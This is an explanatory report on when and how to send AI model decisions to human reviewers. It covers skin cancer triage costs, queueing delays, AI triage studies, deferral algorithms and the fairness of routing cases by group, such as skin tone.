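In its 2024 draft guidance, NICE said that AI tools might not suit older people or people with more than three lesions. The concern about older people was mainly that a dermatologist who examines an older patient's whole body is more likely to find further lesions that nobody had photographed. A second look at the same image would not help with this. The final guidance sets no upper age limit and no review rule for older patients. NICE's experts acknowledged that dermatologists were too short of time for full-body examinations anyway.

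Only one of these rules, the second read for black and brown skin, requires a person to check the model's answer because of the patient's group. Two skin cancer devices are too few to show how common such rules are in medicine, and breast and eye screening programmes may handle their subgroups differently.

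## What does extra review cost in money and waiting time?

A second read of one of DERM's all-clears costs £17 if the company's own dermatologist does it. To judge whether a review rule is worth paying for, a hospital also needs to know the cost of each error that the reviews prevent.

Suppose a hospital pays reviewers £20 a case to decide 500 cases from a subgroup. Ten of the 500 patients have cancer. The model would miss 12% of these cancers and the reviewers would miss 4%, so the expected number of misses falls from 1.2 to 0.4. The hospital spends £10,000 to find 0.8 more cancers, or £12,500 per extra cancer found.

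### The cost of one avoided error

The general formula is

cost per avoided error = *c* ÷ (*p* × (*m* − *r*))

where *c* is the price of a review, *p* is the share of reviewed cases with the disease, *m* is the model's miss rate and *r* is the reviewers' miss rate. In the example, this is 20 ÷ (0.02 × 0.08) = £12,500. The number of cases cancels out, so reviewing twice as many similar cases doubles the bill but doesn't change the cost per cancer.

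The table shows the cost for each extra cancer found at £20 a review.

| Share of cases with cancer | Reviewers miss 2 points fewer | 8 points fewer | 25 points fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £200,000 | £50,000 | £16,000 |
| 2% | £50,000 | £12,500 | £4,000 |
| 5% | £20,000 | £5,000 | £1,600 |

Few hospitals know precisely how the share of cancers their reviewers miss compares with the share the model misses. If the reviewers in the example miss 10% of cancers, each extra cancer found costs £50,000. If they miss 12%, the hospital spends £10,000 without finding any extra cancers.

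False alarms can add to the cost. Suppose the reviewers wrongly flag 10% more of the 490 patients without cancer than the model does, and each false alarm costs £150 for an appointment and perhaps a biopsy. The 49 extra false alarms add £7,350 and raise the cost per cancer to about £21,700.

False alarms strongly affect the choice between deferral and a second read in the invented clinic. The table uses the same prices and assumes that the dermatologist finds 85% of all cancers on dark skin and 70% of those the model missed.

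| | Defer all 1,000 dark-skin photographs | Second read of the 784 all-clears |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | £20,000 | £15,680 |
| False alarms compared with the model alone | 96 fewer (saves £14,400) | 77 more (costs £11,550) |
| Total cost | £5,600 | £27,230 |
| Extra cancers found | 10 | 11.2 |
| Cost per extra cancer | £560 | £2,430 |

Compared with deferral, the second read costs the clinic about £21,600 more and finds 1.2 more cancers, or about £18,000 for each extra cancer. It looks cheaper when its cost is averaged over all the cancers it finds, at £2,430 each. Paying £18,000 may be worthwhile to catch a melanoma early, but may not be for a slow-growing cancer that the patient's doctor would soon find anyway.

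### Why a few more cases can cause long delays

These sums apply if the clinic pays for additional reviewer time. If it gives the extra cases to the same dermatologists instead, it may spend less, but patients will wait longer.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and the time to review one also varies at random. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, start from this model to study radiology departments. If the reviewer can handle *μ* cases a day and *λ* arrive, the reviewer is busy for a share *ρ* = *λ* ÷ *μ* of the time, and the average number of cases waiting or under review is *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*). *Little's law* states that the average time a case spends in a system is the average number of cases there divided by the arrival rate. This gives

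average time in the system = 1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)

The table applies the formula to a reviewer who can handle 100 cases in an eight-hour day.

| Cases arriving per day | Average number in the system | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 80 | 4 | 24 minutes |
| 90 | 9 | 48 minutes |
| 95 | 19 | 96 minutes |
| 99 | 99 | 8 hours |

If a reviewer can handle about 100 cases a day, going from 80 to 95 cases a day increases the work by 19% but makes the average time per case, including waiting, four times as long. A busy reviewer has little spare time to clear the backlog after a rush, and can't make use of idle time from an earlier quiet spell. If 105 cases arrive each day, the backlog grows by about five a day for as long as this continues.

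The effect of a routing rule therefore depends on how busy the reviewers already are. Fifteen more cases a day lengthen the average time by four minutes for a reviewer who already gets 50, but by 72 minutes for one who already gets 80. The invented clinic's dermatologist gets four extra photographs a day, which raise the average time from 24 to 30 minutes if she already gets 80 cases, but from 96 minutes to a full working day if she already gets 95.

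Unlike this model, real departments may have several reviewers or spread work evenly through appointments, which shortens queues. But waits still rise steeply as arrivals approach capacity. In the model, average time depends only on the difference between capacity and arrivals, so a hospital that adds 15 reviews a day needs enough staff to do 15 more a day to keep the average at 24 minutes.

### Who waits under each policy

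Suppose the reviewer has 80 cases a day and a new rule adds 15 from the routed subgroup. The hospital can review all 95 in order of arrival, or put the routed subgroup first or last. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for queues with priorities. The table applies them to a reviewer who finishes the current case before starting a higher-priority one.

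| Policy | Average time for the 15 routed cases | Average time for the 80 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides the subgroup's cases | Almost none | 24 minutes |
| Everyone in order of arrival | 96 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Routed group first | 10 minutes | 112 minutes |
| Routed group last | 7 hours 41 minutes | 28 minutes |

With the rule in place, the average wait across all 95 cases is 96 minutes whatever the order, so giving one group priority just moves the delay to other patients. Because the routed group is small, putting it first adds only 16 minutes to everyone else's wait compared with order of arrival. Putting it last makes its members wait most of a day.

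The type of review also affects which patients wait. In a second read of all-clears, patients the model flags get their referrals at once, and only those it cleared wait. Any cleared patients who have cancer would otherwise have received a false all-clear. Under deferral, patients whose cancers the model would have flagged correctly wait too. In the invented clinic, this affects 24 of the 40 patients with cancer on dark skin.

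### What studies of AI triage have found

Some hospitals already use AI to reorder radiologists' queues, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 devices that do this. Studies of these systems give some idea of which patients wait less and which wait longer. Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA simulated a radiologist who spends half an hour on each brain scan and is busy 80% of the time. In the simulation, an AI moves a scan to the front of the queue if it suspects a blocked large artery, but it doesn't look for bleeding around the brain, which is also urgent.

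As the researchers made the AI more sensitive, patients with a blocked artery saved the most time when the AI wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage. At that setting, the AI added less than 15 minutes to the wait for patients with bleeding. With more false positives, that delay grew to about 50 minutes. Giving priority to an entire subgroup could also delay other patients, because most of the subgroup's members don't have the disease.

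*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation based on working patterns at a Hamburg hospital. An AI ranked chest X-rays by urgency, with collapsed lungs first. The average time to a report fell from 80 to 36 minutes for collapsed lungs and rose from 80 to 114 minutes for normal X-rays. But the AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs and could send those cases to the back of the queue. The longest wait for a patient with a collapsed lung rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes.

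The researchers then set a maximum waiting time, after which an X-ray moved to the front of the queue whatever the AI's result. This reduced the longest wait to 979 minutes and raised the average wait for collapsed lungs by only three minutes.

When AI triage is less sensitive for one group, patients in that group can wait longer. Suppose flagged cases wait 10 minutes and unflagged ones wait 112. If the AI flags 95% of cancers in one group and 60% in another, patients with cancer wait an average of 15 minutes in the first group and 51 in the second.

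The best clinical evidence comes from a randomised trial at five NHS trusts. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved abnormal X-rays up the queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

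The researchers suggest that the trusts lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. Some of the same researchers had found in an earlier study that immediate reporting with same-day CT scans cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days. Saving 13 hours in one queue barely shortens the total wait if the next queue lasts weeks. Likewise, a few hours' delay for human review might do little harm in such a pathway, although the trial didn't test this. False alarms could do more harm because they add patients to the queue for scans.

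Faster triage seems to matter more in stroke care, where a team can treat the patient within minutes. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) cites a study in which AI detection of blocked arteries shortened the time from hospital arrival to the start of the procedure by 23 minutes. It also cites a study in which AI reduced the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 to 19 minutes.

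AI can also shorten waits for everyone if it makes each review faster. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays, first without AI and later with an AI that ordered the queue and drafted reports. The median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute. Average turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes, and it fell almost as much for X-rays that the AI rated normal as for urgent ones.

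The researchers measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, so these figures aren't patients' waiting times. The radiologists did the unaided readings during routine work and the AI-assisted readings later, on a saved set, which may explain part of the improvement.

A faster second read may also be less accurate. The radiologists spent a median of 12 seconds on X-rays that the AI rated normal, down from 2 minutes. The second read is meant to catch X-rays that the AI wrongly rated normal, but the study didn't measure how many of these mistakes the radiologists caught.

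### Routing rules that take the queue into account

Most of the routing rules described so far use a fixed threshold or a fixed price for each review. But an extra case delays other patients more on a busy day than on a quiet one, so some researchers have designed rules that take the length of the queue into account.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms that remove harmful posts. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds. The AI removes posts that score above the higher one, leaves up posts that score below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Fixed thresholds create a backlog when many borderline posts arrive or few reviewers are working, and waste reviewers' time when few borderline posts arrive or many reviewers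 are working.

Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, a post goes to a reviewer only if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the AI outweighs the delay the review would cause. The rule estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The expected harm is greater for posts that people will keep seeing for longer.

In a simulation where the number of reviewers regularly dropped from nine to two, a rule that took the queue into account had losses close to those of an idealised policy with the same staff. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers on duty.

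In another of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, the system had to learn from reviewers' decisions which kinds of post were harmful, and reviewers always took the next post from the longest queue. One kind of post was harmful 95% of the time, but its queue was never the longest, so nobody reviewed those posts and the system never learned to remove them. They solved this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post of a kind the system was still unsure about. If reviewers always work on the largest backlog, a small subgroup could be neglected in the same way.

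Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to language models that answer questions. Their rule sends a question to an expert when

expected cost of an error > cost of a review + cost of the added congestion

Suppose an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and the model has a 40% chance of being wrong, so accepting its answer has an expected cost of 0.40. If the added congestion costs 0.05, review costs 0.30 in total and the question goes to an expert. If a longer queue raises the congestion cost to 0.20, review costs 0.45 and the model's answer stands.

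The model's confidence was the share of 20 attempts that gave the same answer. This was a poor guide to accuracy on a set of medical exam questions. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. The researchers' method uses the experts' answers to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. Until there is enough evidence, it uses a lower estimate than the results so far suggest, which leads to more reviews. On these questions, a rule that treated the model's confidence as its actual accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of the researchers' method.

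Both papers assume that reviewers are always right. This makes review look more valuable than it is, especially for a subgroup whose cases people also find hard.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) accounts for reviewers' errors and sets a separate caseload limit for each reviewer. In the paper's test, nine simulated analysts and a model checked bank account applications that an earlier model had flagged as possible fraud. The system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to get as many correct decisions as possible within the limits.

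Assigning cases as a group, rather than one at a time, avoids wasting the best reviewer's time. Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of being right about case 1 and an 85% chance on case 2, while Ben's chances are 85% and 50%. Each has time for one case. If the system sends case 1 to Anna because she is better at it, Ben gets case 2, and they can expect 1.4 right answers in total. Swapping the cases raises this to 1.7. For the same reason, a clinic's best dermatologist for dark skin shouldn't spend her time on cases that her colleagues can decide nearly as well.

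Alves and colleagues' method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It outperformed sending each case to the best available analyst in five of six scenarios, but did no better than random assignment in the sixth. The researchers warn that a skilled analyst who gets the hardest cases may look worse in performance reviews, and suggest giving every analyst some random cases to compare them more fairly.

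### How to rank cases when reviewers can't see them all

A deployer with too few reviewers should rank cases by how much harm a review is likely to prevent per minute of the reviewer's time. For a second read of all-clears, that amount depends on the patient's risk of cancer, the reviewer's chance of finding a cancer the model missed, and how long the review takes. The table compares three invented kinds of all-clear.

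| Kind of all-clear | Risk of cancer | Missed cancers the reviewer would find | Time per review | Cancers found in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin, score just below the threshold | 6% | 70% | 5 minutes | 5.0 |
| Light skin, score just below the threshold | 2% | 80% | 5 minutes | 1.9 |
| Blurred photograph | 8% | 25% | 10 minutes | 1.2 |

Patients with blurred photographs have the highest risk of cancer, but their photographs come last for review because the reviewer can't see much in them either. Those patients need a new photograph or an examination. The deployer should also subtract the harm caused by any additional false alarms from the benefit of review.

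Group membership affects the ranking because the same score can mean a different risk in each group. A clinic with too little data to estimate the risk at each score can use the group's average. The invented clinic's all-clears are wrong about six times as often on dark skin as on light skin, so reviewing a dark-skin all-clear is about six times as likely to find a cancer if the dermatologist is equally good at finding cancers in both groups. With time for 500 reviews a year, she should spend most of them on dark skin, starting with the scores closest to the threshold. With time for 1,000, she can review all 784 dark-skin all-clears and the 216 least certain ones on light skin.

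The order in which the reviewer reads the chosen cases should also depend on how much harm a delay would do. A suspected melanoma should come before a suspected basal cell carcinoma, even if a review is equally likely to correct the model's answer in both.

Strict ranking can leave some patients waiting indefinitely, because more urgent cases keep arriving. A maximum waiting time like the one in the Hamburg simulation prevents this if reviewers have enough capacity for the cases the clinic has chosen. The clinic should also reserve a few review slots for random audits and for groups it has little evidence about.

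If a rule sends every case from a subgroup to a human reviewer, the clinic can't send fewer cases when reviewers are busy or absent. If the dermatologist falls ill, the clinic has to delay the group's results, pay for another reviewer, or accept some of the model's answers without review. It should decide in advance which to do, and if it will skip some reviews, it should skip those that would prevent the least harm.

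## Is it fair to make human review depend on group membership?

Under a group-based rule, two patients with similar moles can be handled differently because one has darker skin. At the invented clinic, the patient with light skin gets the model's answer at once, while the patient with dark skin waits for a dermatologist. Whether this is unfair to the patient who waits depends largely on what she would get without the rule.

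### The case for using a model only where it works

*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) compares three ways to release a model that works badly for a group with little training data. Under *delayed deployment*, nobody gets the model until it works for everyone. Under *expedited deployment*, everyone gets it once it works for most patients. Under *selective deployment*, only the groups for which it works well get it.

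Suppose that before the clinic had its model, ordinary care missed 20% of cancers on light skin and 30% on dark skin.

| Policy | Missed on light skin (of 460) | Missed on dark skin (of 40) | Gap in miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed: ordinary care for everyone | 92 (20%) | 12 (30%) | 10 points |
| Expedited: the model for everyone | 23 (5%) | 16 (40%) | 35 points |
| Selective: ordinary care for dark skin | 23 (5%) | 12 (30%) | 25 points |
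| Selective: a dermatologist for dark skin | 23 (5%) | 6 (15%) | 10 points |

In this example, selective deployment does at least as well as delay or expedited deployment for both groups. It finds 69 more cancers on light skin than delay does, and no fewer on dark skin. It also finds at least four more cancers on dark skin than expedited deployment does. Group-based deferral, in the last row, is the more generous form of selective deployment.

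Vandersluis and Savulescu's clearest case is the breast cancer model trained only on women, which predicts how they will fare under different treatments. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built it from the health data of almost a million patients. Men with the disease are already 35% more likely to die of it than women are, so the model helps the group that was better off. The argument for releasing it anyway has four premises:

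1. Women with breast cancer need better predictions soon. In the United States, about 300,000 people a year develop the disease and almost 45,000 die of it.
2. Giving women the model doesn't make men's care any worse.
3. Giving it to men as well could harm them, because the developers have so little data on men. Adding that data could also make the model less accurate for women.
4. Making a large number of women wait for the sake of a small number of men would sacrifice too much health for equality.

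The claim that men's care gets no worse is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the clinic cut its ordinary appointments once the model was handling nine-tenths of its patients, and ordinary care then missed 45% of cancers on dark skin instead of 30%. The clinic would miss 18 of these cancers, six more than if it had never bought the model. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend leaving out dark-skinned melanoma patients only as long as those patients' care stays the same.

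Goetz and colleagues also treat selective deployment as a possible interim solution, but their paper isn't independent support because Vandersluis co-wrote it and another co-author, Mihaela van der Schaar, helped build the breast cancer model.

### Whether equality justifies holding a model back

A hospital that can't offer men the model could make the sexes more equal by denying it to women too. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, because it makes women worse off without making men better off. In the table, delay leaves a smaller gap than selective deployment with ordinary care, so a hospital that judged only by the gap would choose delay and miss 69 more cancers.

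*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that research on fair AI has adopted this position by default. It attributes this to *strict egalitarianism*, which judges justice solely by how equal people are. A less strict egalitarian can avoid the objection by saying that delay is better in one respect, equality, but worse overall.

Mert Sabuncu, Alan Wang and Minh Nguyen argued in *NEJM AI* in January 2025 that AI diagnosis should focus on accuracy instead of fairness. In their rebuttal, *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*, Tan and Benos (2025) write that the three would use attributes such as race and gender to get the best performance in each group, and would put this ahead of equality between groups.

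On this view, the clinic should choose the option that gives each group the most accurate diagnosis and ignore any resulting gap between the groups. This supports sending photographs of dark skin to the dermatologist. But it doesn't settle what to do when both groups need the same dermatologist, because more time on one group's cases leaves less for the other's.

To resolve conflicts between groups, Vandersluis and Savulescu use the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Priority View*, which gives extra but not unlimited weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose the dermatologist has time to find either 4 more cancers on dark skin or 10 more on light skin. She should spend the time on dark skin if a cancer found there counts three times as much (12 against 10), but on light skin if it counts only twice as much (8 against 10). The Priority View doesn't specify the weight. However large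 it is, though, delay is never better than selective deployment in the table, because delay finds no extra cancers on dark skin.

*Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics* (Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues, 2024), a published comment on Goetz's paper, questions the numbers used in such comparisons. It contrasts selective deployment with *equitable deployment*, which means holding a model back until it performs equally well across groups. Developers usually test a model under favourable conditions, so patients may lose less by waiting for an equitable model than the test results suggest. If the clinic's model found 95% of cancers on light skin in tests but only 82% in use, the clinic would find about 9 more cancers with selective deployment than with ordinary care, rather than the 69 more expected from the tests.

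Gallifant and colleagues don't say which policy is right. They want every model to go through a silent trial before it affects patients, and they warn that selective deployment can have complicated indirect effects. A silent trial would catch an inflated accuracy figure but not a later cut in ordinary appointments, so a hospital would have to keep checking the care of patients left out of the deployment.

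### Whether the rule adds to historic injustice

Melanoma is a harder case than breast cancer in men. In the United States, about 30 light-skinned patients get it for every dark-skinned one, so developers again have little data on the smaller group. But dark-skinned patients have also had worse access to care and good reason to distrust medical research, such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiments. If light-skinned patients get a new tool first, they gain one more advantage over people who were already worse off.

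Vandersluis and Savulescu examine this question using DermAssist, a skin-checking app that Google released in Europe in 2021 for all skin tones. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train its underlying model, and one of the 4,146 used to validate it, showed the darkest skin type. The model covered 26 conditions, so it had no examples of many of them on the darkest skin. There are no public data on how well the app works for patients with this skin type. They therefore ask what Google should have done if the app helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones.

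They argue that a selective release would differ from turning dark-skinned patients away from an emergency room, because a hospital can end that exclusion by changing its policy, but no policy can produce an accurate model without data. They admit that the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to reach these patients, which weakens the distinction. They also point out that Google, worth $1.5 trillion, could presumably afford better data than a university team.

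Vandersluis and Savulescu conclude that past injustice doesn't rule out selective deployment but does create duties to the excluded group:

- Tell patients why the model excludes them and when that should change.
- Collect the missing data urgently.
- Make it easier and cheaper for them to see a professional, and train professionals better on diverse patients.
- Consider more sensitive tests for them, even at the cost of more false alarms.

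A clinic fulfils part of this list if it sends photographs of dark skin to a dermatologist, but none of it if it only stops using the model on them.

The argument covers only models that do the excluded group more harm than good. If ordinary care found only half the cancers on dark skin, a model that found 60% would be an improvement, and withholding it would hurt these patients unless the clinic had something better to offer. In that case, Vandersluis and Savulescu would release the model to everyone and tell each group how accurate it is for them. They also limit their conclusions to rare conditions. Diabetes affects darker-skinned patients disproportionately, and developers have ample opportunity to collect data on it, so leaving these patients out would be much harder to excuse.

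Goetz and colleagues distinguish biological grounds for exclusion, such as sex, from social ones, which may carry past marginalisation into new systems. Skin tone is partly biological and partly social. Pigment changes how a lesion looks in a photograph, so the clinic has a reason to route cases by skin tone now. But the shortage of photographs of darker skin also has social causes, so the clinic and the developer have a duty to end the rule as soon as they can.

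### The burden of being sent to a person

Human review can burden the people whose cases go to a reviewer. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a defendant who stays in jail until another hearing and a patient who must undergo invasive tests. A delayed loan may hurt a poorer applicant more than a richer one, even if both would repay it.

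If each of the clinic's 1,000 patients with dark skin waits two days for the dermatologist, they wait 2,000 days in total. Deferral finds 10 more cancers, one for every 200 days of waiting, and prevents 96 false alarms. Most people would probably accept a two-day wait for a better chance of catching a cancer, but most of these patients would have received the same answer from the model without waiting.

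The tradeoff is worse when the reviewer can't get information that the model lacks. A dermatologist can order a biopsy, but a loan officer has no similar way to find out whether an applicant will repay. *Unequal Uncertainty* discusses a lender that hides uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay may then go through different processes, one slower and more dependent on which officer gets the file.

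The paper compares this with *selective friction*, in which the officer always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag appears if the model is uncertain. Every applicant keeps whatever benefit the tool brings, although it is unclear whether the flag improves decisions. The clinic can reduce the burden on routed patients by using a second read instead of deferral, or by putting them at the front of the dermatologist's queue.

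### Judging people by a crude category

The clinic's model classifies 792 of the 1,000 dark-skin photographs correctly, so about four in five of the patients the clinic sends to the dermatologist didn't need her review. Those patients can reasonably object that the clinic treats them as a skin type rather than as individuals.

Tan and Benos add that racial categories reflect biology poorly. African populations are more genetically diverse than those of other continents, yet diagnostic models often treat "Black" as a single category. Using race this way can spread the false idea that racial groups are biologically distinct, and draw attention away from causes such as unequal access to care. A category also captures little of how disadvantages combine, as they may for a Black woman on a low income.

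Any statistical rule treats people partly according to how similar cases turned out. Routing cases by the model's confidence does this too, though without naming a social group. The clinic can still make its rule less crude by grading skin tone instead of looking up ethnicity, and by also considering the model's confidence.

Using narrower groups also causes problems. Tan and Benos criticise broad labels but warn that finer ones leave less data per group and increase privacy risks. In breast cancer, Vandersluis and Savulescu foresee several exclusions, which might cover trans women and very young women as well as men. Goetz and colleagues note that the patients for whom a model fails may not form a group defined by sex, age or ethnicity. If nobody can reliably identify the patients whom the model would harm, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying it for everyone. That would be very restrictive,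 since most models probably fail for some patients whom nobody can identify in advance. Yet a model with scattered errors may still do every identifiable group more good than ordinary care.

### Stigma and privacy

A patient who learns that her case needs special handling because of her skin may feel judged. Tan and Benos worry that communities that have been treated poorly in the past will lose trust in healthcare if its tools seem unfair. They also worry that patients often know little about how hospitals use and share their data.

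Routing can also reveal which group a person belongs to. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that patterns of deferral in a loan system could leak demographic information. Skin tone is visible anyway, but a hospital might route patients by HIV status or psychiatric history. If it reviewed the cases of 1,000 patients with HIV and nobody else, anyone who saw that a case had gone to review would know the patient had HIV. Adding 1,000 cases from other patients would reduce that certainty to a 50% chance but double the cost of review.

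Keeping the rule itself secret would be a bad solution, because patients and regulators couldn't challenge a rule they didn't know about. Vandersluis and Savulescu think that explaining the reasons protects the dignity of excluded patients. The wording of the explanation matters, because "your case is uncertain" suggests that something is wrong with the patient, while "we haven't tested this software enough on skin like yours" places the fault with the software. The hospital can publish the rule and still keep each patient's routing record private.

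### Whether the rule lets developers off the hook

Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that selective deployment could reward companies for building a model that works only for the majority. A developer could save money on data, release a "majority" version and vaguely promise to include everyone else later. They want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason, and that the developer has a suitable plan for ending it and keeps to its schedule. They also suggest public funding where companies really can't afford to include a small group.

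If a person quietly handles a group's cases, customers may not notice that the model doesn't work for that group. Google appears to send some questionable DermAssist images to a person before users get a result. Vandersluis and Savulescu see this as a potentially elegant way to serve under-represented patients, but they also compare it to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "machine" with a man inside.

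Releasing the model for everyone also puts little pressure on the developer to improve it if nobody measures its errors by group. A routing rule at least identifies the group and produces a bill for the reviews. If the hospital pays that bill, the developer can ignore it, but a contract that charges the developer for each extra review gives it a reason to improve the model. The NHS instead puts pressure on the developer by requiring evidence on dark skin before DERM can be used routinely on anyone.

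Some groups may be too small for a developer ever to include, and a hospital should plan and pay for human review of their cases as a permanent service. Patients who are included later gain something from the wait, because the model's use on others will already have exposed some of its faults.

### Patients who want a person but get the model

People outside the group may see human review as a privilege. The clinic's model misses 23 cancers on light skin and 16 on dark skin, but no dermatologist looks at the photographs of light skin.

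Many professionals share the concern about care without people. *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care*, a review of studies, found that harm to patients and the lack of a human touch were among their most frequent worries. They also feared that AI would not cope with the diversity of patients, but they expected it to give more consistent care, unaffected by a clinician's tiredness or mood. The review covers professionals, so it doesn't show what patients would choose.

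The clinic can tell a patient with light skin that the model is more accurate for her than the dermatologist. If the dermatologist finds 89% of cancers on light skin, sending all light-skin cases to the dermatologist instead of the model would raise the number of missed cancers from 23 to about 51. Having the dermatologist also check the light-skin cases that the model cleared would help, but the dermatologist would find far more missed cancers per hour by checking cleared cases on dark skin. A clinic that gives every patient's health the same weight would therefore review those first.

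This reply doesn't satisfy someone who wants a human reviewer for other reasons, such as having someone to question or hold responsible. The clinic could let any patient ask for a dermatologist, after clearly warning her about the wait and telling her which option is more accurate for her. If many patients accepted, the clinic would need to reserve places in the queue for the routed group.

### What a deployer could make equal

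A deployer that wants to treat two groups equally has to decide what to equalise, because the possible aims can conflict. It could equalise the share of cases that go to a person, the waiting time, the model's error rate on the cases it decides, or the error rate of the final decisions.

Suppose groups A and B each include 100 patients with a disease. Group A has 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, while group B has 40 easy and 60 hard. The model misses 5% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. Reviewers miss 5% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, and a review takes two days. Each table cell gives the figure for group A, then group B.

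| Policy | Cases reviewed | Average wait in days | Model's miss rate on cases it decides | Final misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 14% and 32% | 14 and 32 |
| Review every hard case | 20 and 60 | 0.4 and 1.2 | 5% and 5% | 6 and 8 |
| Equal review rates | 40 and 40 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 5% and 20% | 6 and 16 |
| Equal final misses | 15 and 60 | 0.3 and 1.2 | 8% and 5% | 8 and 8 |

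Reviewing 40 cases from each group takes as much work as reviewing every hard case, but it doubles the misses in group B. This happens because the model decides 20 of group B's hard cases while reviewers look at 20 easy cases from group A, on which they do no better than the model.

Making final misses equal across the two groups requires levelling down. Reviewers already see all of group B's hard cases, so the only way to close the gap is to stop reviewing five hard cases from group A. Two more patients in group A then go undiagnosed, and nobody in group B benefits.

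The hospital could equalise average waits without equalising review rates. It could review every hard case but put group B's first. If group B's hard cases took 32 hours and group A's took four days, both groups would wait 0.8 days on average, but a hard case from group A would wait three times as long as an equally hard case from group B.

For a disease that is dangerous to miss, the hospital should care most about the number of cases still missed after review, and reviewing every hard case leads to the fewest. The groups get 20 and 60 reviews because the hospital applies the same standard to both. Mitton and colleagues make a similar argument about their models of pupils' maths answers. The models left 15% to 18% of predictions to teachers for younger year groups and 22% to 29% for older ones. The researchers don't consider this unfair, because older pupils probably get harder questions.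 This explanation is sensible, but the review rates alone can't confirm it.

Canetti and colleagues show that aiming for equality only among the cases that the model decides can produce strange results. They consider four measures: the share of people with a condition whom the model misses, the share of people without it whom the model wrongly flags, the share of positive answers that are right, and the share of negative answers that are right. If the condition is more common in one group, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all four across groups. But it can equalise them among the cases it decides if it defers enough of the others.

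In the following example, a model gives people either a high or a low score. There are two new groups, C and D, each with 100 people. In both groups, 80% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score have the condition. The model flags everyone with a high score.

| | Group C | Group D | Group D after deferring 80 low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Low scores | 50 | 90 | 10 |
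| True cases missed | 20% | 69% | 20% |
| False alarms among people without the condition | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| Positive answers that are right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Negative answers that are right | 80% | 80% | 80% |

After deferral, the two groups match on every measure, but 80 people in group D have to wait for a human reviewer. The model's confidence was no lower for them than for the 10 low scorers it kept. The model deferred them only so that group D's remaining cases would have the same mix of scores as group C's.

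Canetti and colleagues tried this on 5,278 American defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. To equalise all four measures by deferring only Black defendants, they had to defer about 36% of all decisions, or about 60% of the Black defendants. They had to defer about 25% of all decisions when they deferred only White defendants, and about the same when they deferred equal shares of both groups. Each method was more likely to defer people with very high or very low scores, about whom the tool was relatively confident. A simpler method deferred fewer than 20% of decisions, all with middling scores, but equalised only the two measures of how often the tool's answers are right. It also held Black defendants to a much stricter standard than White ones.

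Equal figures across groups for the model's own decisions also don't make the whole process fair. A judge still decides the deferred cases, and unless the judge and the model are close to perfect, the combined decisions can't be equal on all four measures.

The error rate of a model that defers depends on how deferrals are counted. Suppose that out of 100 healthy patients, a model flags 20, clears 60 and defers 20. Its false-alarm rate is 25% (20 of 80) if the hospital ignores the deferred patients, 20% if it counts deferrals as correct, and 40% if it counts them as errors. Canetti and colleagues suggest that counting them as correct may suit a case where the next step is a highly accurate test. It would be misleading if the next step keeps someone in jail. Anyone who compares error rates across groups should therefore state how they counted deferrals.

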